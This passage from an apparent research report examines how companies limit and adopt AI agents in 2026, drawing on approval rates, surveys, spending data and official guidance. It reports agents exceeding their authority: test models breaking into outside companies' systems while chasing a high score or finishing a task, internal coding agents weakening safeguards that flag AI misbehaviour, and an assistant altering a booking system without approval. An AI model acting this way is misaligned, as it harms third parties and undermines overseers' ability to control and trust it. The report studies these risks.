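Human approval is a common limit, but it may prevent very little harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026, updated October) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

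Anthropic tested how well people review an agent's permission requests. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task in an artificial environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A second AI system that checks each action and blocks risky ones stopped 89% of the same commands.

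The testers were not working on their own code, and real engineers might take more care with a system they are responsible for. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic used these figures to promote its own product, but the drop in attention over a session is easy to believe.

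From August 14, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. It kept the feature optional for Enterprise customers at first so that administrators could review the change, and in October it again promised them notice before changing their default. Business caution therefore delayed a loosening of limits by at least a few weeks. The delay probably did not make those customers safer if their employees were approving nearly everything by hand.

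Automatic review also makes autonomy harder to measure. An agent with an automatic reviewer acts more often without human involvement, but it may also be more likely to be stopped before it does harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Where people do read everything, their time limits how much work agents can do. Suppose an agent takes 360 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to approve (both figures are invented). One agent then needs an hour of a person's day, and six need six hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*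 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found the same bottleneck at much less advanced companies. All the companies at Level 2 required a person to verify the agents' work, and one under safety regulation required two people to review code. Approval rules can therefore slow the spread of agents from task to task, even at a company that already uses agents and wants to use them more.

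### What a provider's logs leave out

Logs have a clear advantage over surveys because they record what very large numbers of people did over time. They are good evidence that Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but weak evidence of why. An engineer may approve every action because of a company rule, a bad experience or the default setting, and the log would look the same. Logs also exclude companies that refused to use agents.

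The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and in checks Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But the records don't include any later review by a customer's staff. Anthropic also can't always distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the riskiest actions in its sample may not have been real.

Each sample also favours some kinds of work. The sample of tool calls gives more weight to agents that take many steps, such as coding agents, than to agents that take only one or two. The June study covers only sessions in which a person was exchanging messages with Claude Code, so it omits a substantial amount of automated use, where autonomy is presumably highest. All of these figures also come from one provider.

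### Official advice on agents

Governments have begun to recommend limits like these. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

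Organisations should give agents narrow permissions at first, extend them in stages, and reduce them after failures. A person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

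The agencies give several reasons for these limits. In one example, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence. The agent carried out the request correctly, so a more accurate model could do the same. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require a restart. Only tighter permissions help in both cases.

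In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval. The agent reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. That customer bore part of the harm but had no say in how much freedom the agent had. A user who only wants a place in the class has little reason to pay for stricter limits.

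The guidance can't explain most of the limits companies already had. Pan and colleagues' interviewees were using read-only access and approval steps in 2025, and PYMNTS ran its survey the same month the guidance appeared. In some respects, companies are less cautious than the agencies recommend. The agencies advise using agents only for non-sensitive tasks, but 69% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential data.

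The advice published by the six government agencies is general and imposes no legal duty. It may affect when companies loosen their limits more than whether they set them. Managers can cite it as a reason to keep the limits in place. A manager who gives an agent access to payments must now justify going against it, and would look worse if something went wrong.

### Which tasks get agents first

Companies tend to give agents work that someone can check easily. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A developer can run code to see whether it works, but a team whose agent helps with insurance approvals may learn of an error only when a patient's treatment is delayed or someone loses money. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found the same division within software companies. Most reported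 uses were close to code, where tests and logs give some evidence of success, while there are fewer ways to check decisions about what to build or how to structure it.

Ease of checking is only one possible explanation. Software engineers built the first agents and built them for their own work. AI models may also be better at code than at other tasks, partly because developers can train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. These explanations are hard to separate, but none of them depends on companies being more afraid of agents outside software.

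Companies also start by using agents internally, where mistakes stay inside the company. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly serve employees and 40% mainly serve outside customers. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because errors there were less serious and experts were at hand. Outside software, companies often use AI to prepare material for people to use. Among the wholesalers in PYMNTS's sample, writing contracts and proposals was one of the two most common uses, at 75%.

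From there, many teams plan to extend the agent's powers gradually. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025, using AI models with human checks. Speakers described starting with simple tasks, testing thoroughly and giving agents more autonomy as results came in from real use. Conference speakers are probably more successful than average, and teams may not carry out the plans they announce to loosen limits.

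Claude Code's records show that users moved somewhat towards work in which a mistake can affect a running system. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. However, the records include hobby projects as well as companies, and VentureBeat's surveys suggest that organisations became less willing to allow unreviewed changes to live systems that summer.

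Firms are likely to wait longest before giving agents tasks where errors appear late, can't be undone or could injure someone. There are exceptions, such as the agents Anthropic found that appeared to trade cryptocurrency with very little supervision, though it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study was more typical. It used AI to search its product information but not to write code for embedded devices, because that code remained difficult to review and debug. An agent's work in law, medicine and finance is also hard to check, because checking it can take nearly as much expertise as doing it. A better model would make fewer mistakes in these fields, but a company would still have to pay an expert to look for them.

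## Adoption before and after the agent incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that agents under test had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Businesses heard about this at roughly the same time, and the news was about agents exceeding their authority rather than making more mistakes. The disclosures are therefore a rough natural experiment that allows a comparison of companies' behaviour before and after. If fear of losing control holds companies back, their use of AI, or the powers they give agents, should have changed after late July.

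### The disclosures and the training pauses

The first case was in July, when several OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's case involved three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked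 three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases have similar explanations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 continued to believe it was in a simulation despite seeing evidence to the contrary, and that it would take harmful actions to complete its task. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the breach, concluded that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score and were not carrying out a longer-term scheme.

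Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI paused some training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test |
| July 30 | Anthropic makes the first of its disclosures |
| August | Meta confirms a case |
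| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| About September 1 | Anthropic says that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| September | Google confirms its case |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay calling for slower frontier development |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

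The pauses affected future models and left existing ones on sale, so they could not by themselves have reduced AI use that summer. They could delay later releases, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. If adoption slows in 2027, the cause may be caution among developers rather than among their customers.

A company could reasonably have ignored the incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and an agent that drafts letters for a bank has a very different task and different tools. So if companies didn't react, that would not prove they don't care about controlling their agents.

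### Fewer plans to let agents act alone

Of the evidence here, only VentureBeat's surveys on unreviewed changes to live software directly cover what agents are allowed to do. Plumb gives the results for July and August.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisations with autonomous agents** | | |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
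| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| **Reliability spending expected to grow most** | | |
| Human review | 31% | 30% |
| Monitoring of live systems | 30% | 26% |
| Automated evaluation | 19% | 21% |
| Safety and policy evaluation | 16% | 11% |

The fall from 75% to 56% was probably not due to chance alone. The July survey had 108 respondents and the August survey 140, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). If the same share of respondents had agents in July as in August (84%), two random samples of these sizes would put the true fall between about 6 and 32 percentage points.

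The samples were not random, though, and VentureBeat surveyed a separate group each month. Plumb notes that 53% of the August respondents were final purchasing decision-makers, up from 44% in July. That change can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in both months, so having more of them should have raised the overall figure.

A bigger problem for comparing the surveys is that the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. That rise is larger than the fall in willingness to allow unreviewed changes. Few organisations adopt such tools that quickly, so the August survey probably reached a different mix of companies, which may have been more careful with agents all along.

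The July figure may also have been unusually high. In June, about two-thirds of organisations allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, according to VentureBeat results republished by Machine Learning Times. If that share also covers only organisations with agents, the fall from June to August is about 11 points, not 19. If it covers all respondents, the share among organisations with agents is nearly 80%, and the fall is larger.

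VentureBeat gives the months of its surveys but not the days, so they can be matched to the incidents only loosely. Most July respondents probably answered before Anthropic's first disclosure, and August respondents could have heard about both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But the Hugging Face attack was public before the end of July, and the August survey may still have been open when Meta's case came out. Google's case and Amodei's essay came too late to affect either survey.

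Respondents may instead have insisted on human approval because agents had failed in front of customers, but the July survey gives some reason to doubt this. According to Renascence, organisations that had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail in production were moving faster than others toward removing human review. The failures need not have caused this, because the companies that use agents most will have both more failures and more ambitious plans. Still, if such failures had been enough to make respondents insist on human approval, the July survey should have shown some sign of it.

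The spending answers don't suggest a new fear of disobedient agents either. A slightly smaller share of respondents chose safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should, but the drop could easily be due to chance. The share choosing human review didn't change. Respondents picked the area where spending would grow most, so they could be planning to spend more on several. But a company can announce that it will keep human approval without spending anything, whereas better tests and more reviewers cost money.

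Part of the change is also in companies' plans. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already let them make some changes without review, and another 24% were working toward allowing this within a year. If a company in the second group dropped its plan, its AI use this autumn would look the same.

### The Census series through November

The US Census Bureau's business survey is the best place to look for a wider retreat from AI. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who tracks the survey, has figures through mid-November. The dates below are when the Bureau collected the answers.

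| Collection period | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| November 17–30, 2025 | 17.3% |
| April 20–May 3, 2026 | 19.8% |
| July 13–26 | 21.5% |
| July 27–August 9 | 21.8% |
| August 10–23 | 22.4% |
| August 24–September 6 | 23.2% |
| September 7–20 | 23.8% |
| September 21–October 4 | 23.8% |
| October 5–18 | 24.6% |
| October 19–November 1 (new wording) | 24.2% |
| November 2–15 (new wording) | 25.0% |

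From November to late July, the share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point per survey. At that pace it would have reached 23.0% by mid-October, but it reached 24.6%, with growth after late July about twice as fast as before. If the incidents had driven businesses away from AI, several surveys in a row should have come in below the earlier trend.

A single low figure would have been weak evidence of a decline in adoption. If about one business in ten responds, as in the winter survey on reasons for not using AI, each figure is based on about 20,000 answers and has a margin of error of at least half a percentage point. Measured use fell by 1.4 percentage points between two surveys last winter and recovered within about a month.

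AI use did not fall either among large companies, which are the most likely to run agents on important systems. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys collected between July 27 and October 18. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI, up from about 30% in the comparable average early in the year.

The Census Bureau also changed its sample that summer. It replaces the whole sample every year, and its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) gives July 26 as the last day of collection from the old one. The new businesses therefore seem to have started answering on July 27, three days before Anthropic's first disclosure. If the new sample contained more AI users, it could have hidden a small drop in use. But it would not explain why use rose another 2.8 points over the following ten weeks, when all the answers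 came from the new sample.

### Two changes of wording

Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the Census Bureau broadened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that some respondents had said in interviews that the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as a producer. Measured use nearly doubled with the new question, though actual use had not suddenly doubled.

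The Bureau also collected no data during the government shutdown of October and early November 2025. There is no comparable figure for the previous autumn, so it is impossible to check whether AI use usually grows faster in autumn.

Because of an executive order, the survey has asked since October 19, 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau also replaced its examples of the technology. The first figure under the new wording was 0.4 points lower than the last under the old one, and the next was 0.8 points higher. The initial drop could come from confusion over the new name, chance, or an actual fall in use, so it would be a mistake to read it as a delayed reaction to the incidents.

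A more basic limit is that the survey measures the use of any kind of AI. If 5% of businesses used agents and a tenth of those gave up AI entirely after the incidents (both figures are invented), total use would fall by half a percentage point, which the survey could easily miss. The Census figures rule out businesses abandoning AI in large numbers, but businesses could have heavily restricted their agents without changing those figures.

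### What businesses paid for

Spending records can show smaller changes, because a company that uses its agents less will usually pay for fewer tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts the share of its customers that pay for AI each month. Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses, but that a business can pay for a product without using it. Ramp's count also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

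The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026, or about one point a month. September's gain was slightly smaller, at 0.66 points. In October the share rose by a full point to 56.8%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). September's slower growth is well within the series' normal variation, so there is no visible break in the trend here either.

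Monthly spending per employee also increased. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives July figures that can be compared with Kharazian's October figures, assuming both use the same method.

| Businesses, by AI spending | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,400 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | About $650 | $801 |
| Typical business | About $12 | $16.32 |

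The typical business spent about a third more in October than in July, though it still spent very little. Total spending reflects a few technology companies more than business in general. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

Total spending grew by 1.65% from September to October, with token spending up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The average price of a token fell by 21% over the same month. If that fall applied to all the spending, businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens for about the same money, so the slow growth in spending may reflect lower prices rather than caution.

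Business spending shifted slightly toward the most capable models. The share that went to the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October. Caution might have moved customers the other way, toward weaker models that seem easier to control.

Kharazian reports that spending by engineering teams, the main users of coding agents, fell from a peak earlier in the summer. This is closer to what one would expect after a scare, but their usage was still rising, so cheaper tokens explain the drop better than a retreat from agents does. Customer support teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks they may be using AI for customer service chatbots, which a company alarmed by the break-ins would probably not be expanding.

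The two developers that had the first incidents also kept their customers. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, up 1.1 points in a month, and 40.6% paid OpenAI, the same as in September. OpenAI's share had levelled off in late 2025, long before its models broke into Hugging Face. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, grew fastest, with its share rising 2.2 points to 6.3%. Some customers may have wanted a supplier that was not in the news for break-ins, but Kharazian attributes the growth to SpaceXAI's coding tool and popular agent. Businesses that chose its agent for either reason were still adopting agents.

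### Hardly any use at weekends

Agents may still be doing less on their own than their developers suggest. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when Ramp's customers use AI. If agents worked around the clock, their use would probably be spread fairly evenly over the week, with about 14% on Sundays. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

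The fall in Sunday's share may not be a result of the incidents. The lower figure covers July to September, but the two quarters compared are nine months apart, so the fall could have begun well before July. Sunday's share can also drop while Sunday use grows. If businesses used more than about 1.6 times as many tokens per week in the later quarter, they used more on Sundays too. Token purchases were growing so fast that this very probably happened. As AI spreads from start-ups that work at weekends to ordinary offices that don't, the Sunday share should fall even if nobody changes what agents are allowed to do. Agents that answer customers will also be busiest when customers are most active.

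Other spending figures are less useful for dating a change. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and more than half of its revenue comes from businesses. This shows that demand was large that summer but not whether its growth had slowed. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts business spending on AI at $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the 2025 figure, but a yearly total could hide weak spending in August. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

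### Whether plans fell through

If security reviews or second thoughts delayed companies that had planned to adopt AI, fewer companies would be using it than had said they would. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels tested this by using the Census surveys to compare the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it once that time had passed.

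According to TechInformed, firms' forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that AI use would rise by more than a quarter within half a year, but it rose by only 14%. Growth then exceeded expectations for a while. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between planned and actual use in the first half of 2025, when about 9% had planned to use AI.

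The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that predictions were off by an average of two percentage points or less, though accuracy varied a great deal between industries. A two-point error is small today, but it would have been very large in 2023, when only about 4% of businesses said they used AI. Actual use fell about half a point short of predictions that year, which meant that nearly half of the expected growth didn't happen.

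By 2026, businesses as a whole were not adopting AI noticeably later than they had planned. The size of any shortfall depends on which survey answers are compared. In the longer winter survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, 22% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. In the six regular surveys taken half a year later, an average of 21.1% were using it, which suggests a shortfall of about one percentage point. This may overstate the delay, because a business that used AI in the spring but not in the two weeks before the later survey had followed its plan but was not counted as a user.

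These averages can hide companies that changed their minds. If 3% of businesses dropped their plans to use AI and another 3% started using it without having planned to, expected and actual use would still match. The comparison also can't detect caution that companies had already included in their forecasts. A business that intends to wait for better security will say that it won't use AI in the next six months, and its forecast will be correct if it waits. The results are therefore evidence against unplanned delay, but they don't show how much delay companies plan.

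Highfill and Samuels' comparison ends before the incidents, but the same test can be applied to the months after them. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and early May 2026, before the incidents were known, expected to use AI within six months. By mid-October, after the incidents, 24.6% were using it, a larger share than had expected to.

### What else changed that summer

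None of these series can show how fast AI would have spread without the incidents. Suppose lower prices and better models would have raised the share of businesses using AI by four points, but the incidents kept one business in a hundred from using it. The share would still have risen by three points, which would hide the incidents' effect.

The other changes that summer mostly made AI more attractive. Tokens became much cheaper, SpaceXAI gave customers another supplier, and new models such as GPT-6 Astra came into use. In mid-August, Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for many Claude Code users, so their agents asked for approval less often. That same month, VentureBeat's respondents became more favorable to human approval. The change in default may have affected how much agents did on their own more than any company's opinion of them did.

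Together, the figures make it unlikely that the incidents greatly delayed the use of AI in general. They are compatible with a small delay, and with companies deciding to supervise agents more closely. VentureBeat's surveys give some support for closer supervision, but they are weak evidence because the two groups of respondents seem to have differed in other ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic could learn much more from their own records by comparing customers whose agents had access to live systems with customers who used only chatbots, before and after July 30. Prices and new models would affect both groups, but news of agents breaking into other companies' systems should mainly affect the first. If customers in the first group kept their agents but started requiring approval for more actions, the incidents would have changed how companies use agents without reducing how many use them.

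## How frontier capability spreads without a cautious corporate buyer

A company's security review can only hold back an agent that someone submits to it. AI developers use their own agents without needing a customer's approval, employees sign up for tools their employers haven't approved, and anyone can download some capable models for free. Frontier capability can therefore spread quickly while many large companies are still deciding what to allow.

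### Agents inside AI laboratories

OpenAI's researchers give much of their work to agents. In October 2026, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. OpenAI published the estimates in November, and EconoTimes reported them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September figures below are calculated from the increases given in that article.

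| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily use by the median researcher | About $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily use by a researcher at the 90th percentile | About $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the agents may have improved less than the table suggests. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The dollar values are based on customer list prices, which OpenAI does not pay. Even so, the typical business among Ramp's customers spent only about $16 per employee in October.

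Customers' caution does little to slow OpenAI's use of its own agents, because the company needs no contract or outside approval and can put a model to work before selling it. Its researchers also value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and the answers might change if real jobs were at stake.

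Competition is another reason for developers to press ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. He reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. By Anthropic's own index, which relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

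Developers restrict their own agents, especially after accidents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company shut down a service used for training on July 20 because agents had compromised its research systems. On August 7, it added restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training fell by 59% for Astra-class models and rose by 17% for other models. The other models had been using about three times as much, so their increase offset about 85% of the fall. The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model, but most of the computing power it lost moved to other models.

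Customers have no direct control over what can go wrong when an AI company uses agents internally. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A bank's rule that its own agent needs approval for every action does not prevent such incidents at OpenAI. Customers could punish OpenAI afterwards by leaving, but the share of businesses using Ramp that pay OpenAI was the same in October as in September. Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the company. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

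If agents speed up research, a cautious company may fall further behind the frontier even if it adopts new models as quickly as before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that pace, a company that takes a year to approve a model falls behind by an amount of progress that used to take nearly two years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and did not come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

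### Tools that employers haven't approved

Employees can also start using agents before their company has decided whether to allow them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (April 2026) found that 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unauthorised agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey of 445 IT and security professionals.

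An organisation with one forgotten test agent counts the same in that 54% as one with a hundred agents reading customer records. Respondents could report only the agents they had found, so the true number may be higher. Even for the agents they knew about, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters had a defined owner. If an agent has no owner, it may keep unneeded permissions or run longer than it should without anyone noticing.

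The survey also found that 53% of organisations had agents that sometimes exceeded their permissions, and that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. Zenity (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only research suppliers but sends one a request for a quote. The survey's figures cover approved agents too, so they don't show that unapproved agents behave worse. The findings also help Zenity sell its software.

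*AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries, commissioned in March 2026 by Okta, which sells software for controlling who can access company systems. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without approval, and 24% did so regularly. All of these workers had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the share among employees in general is presumably lower. The question also covered chatbots and writing assistants, which can't act on company systems the way an agent can.

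Workers gave several reasons for using unapproved tools:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Using their own account is easier | 80% |
| Their team already does it and considers it normal | 78% |
| Approval is too slow or difficult | 57% |
| Approved tools don't meet their needs | 49% |
| They didn't know they needed approval | 6% |

If these percentages refer to the workers who had used unapproved tools, as seems likely, about 30% of all the workers surveyed had done so partly because approval was slow or difficult. Their companies' caution did not prevent them from using AI and may have led them to hide it. But convenience and habit were more common reasons, so much of this use would probably continue even if approval took a day. Okta, which sells products for this purpose, sensibly concludes that companies should make the approved route the easiest one.

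In the United States, 67% of workers said they had used unapproved AI, compared with 31% in France and 32% in Germany. The French and German figures rest on only about 50 workers each if the workers were split among countries in the same proportions as Okta's whole sample, but the gap with the United States is still too large to plausibly be due to chance. French and German workers may follow the rules more closely, or they may be less willing to admit breaking them.

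Unapproved use makes companies look more cautious than they are. A firm may report in a government survey that it doesn't use AI while its staff use it every day, and company spending records don't include subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. These subscriptions are cheap. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

Employees who use an unapproved agent can't give it more access than they have themselves. A sales assistant can connect one to her email but usually can't let it change the company's payment system. The agent may still do harm, because it runs without the limits and records the company would have required. More than 20% of the workers who used unapproved tools had shared passwords or other login details with an AI tool. Strict approval rules thus hide some of the spread of AI, mostly in tasks that one person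 can do alone, but still delay its use in shared systems.

### Cheaper models that companies can download

Some companies choose models for their price and flexibility and accept risks that others would not. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that American businesses are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a company can download and adapt a model and run it on its own computers. The committees attribute the trend to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier.

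The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Sacra notes that one of Cursor's own models builds on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

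Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not appear in those developers' sales. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, especially since the committees chose to investigate them. The two chairmen want Congress to support American alternatives, and the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the findings under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted".

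These companies are not necessarily less cautious than others. The committees acknowledge that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. For a company that won't send customer records to an outside provider, the cheaper choice is also the more cautious one. But the company then takes on the risks that the model may behave badly in ways ordinary tests miss and may be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

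Downloadable models also reach people who have no interest in controlling them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from such a model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. A bank's caution about using agents does not prevent criminals from using such a model to attack it.

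Prices are falling even for companies that stay with American providers. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later.

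Roodman and Bye consider the estimate reasonable but inexact, because benchmarks differ from real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark or level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier developers' own models are quickly becoming cheaper for the same performance. However, the House committees found no downloadable American model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

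As AI gets cheaper, human supervision also makes up a larger share of a task's cost. Suppose a task costs $1 in AI and $1 in a person's time to check the result (both figures are invented). If the price of AI falls 13-fold over a year, the AI then costs 8 cents and the check still costs $1. Removing the check would have saved half the total cost at first, but would now save 93%. Companies under pressure to cut costs therefore have a growing reason to drop human approval, or to replace it with a second AI system that checks the first.

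Companies that already use AI have objected to its cost as well as its risks. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" for AI developers. Cheap models probably speed the spread of AI overall, but they also shift some adoption away from the newest models and from the providers whose safeguards a cautious customer could influence.

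### Whether cautious customers could cut off the money

Frontier models are expensive to develop, and businesses pay for much of that work. If large regulated companies such as banks and insurers limited their use of agents, developers might have less to spend on the next generation of models, which would also slow research inside the laboratories.

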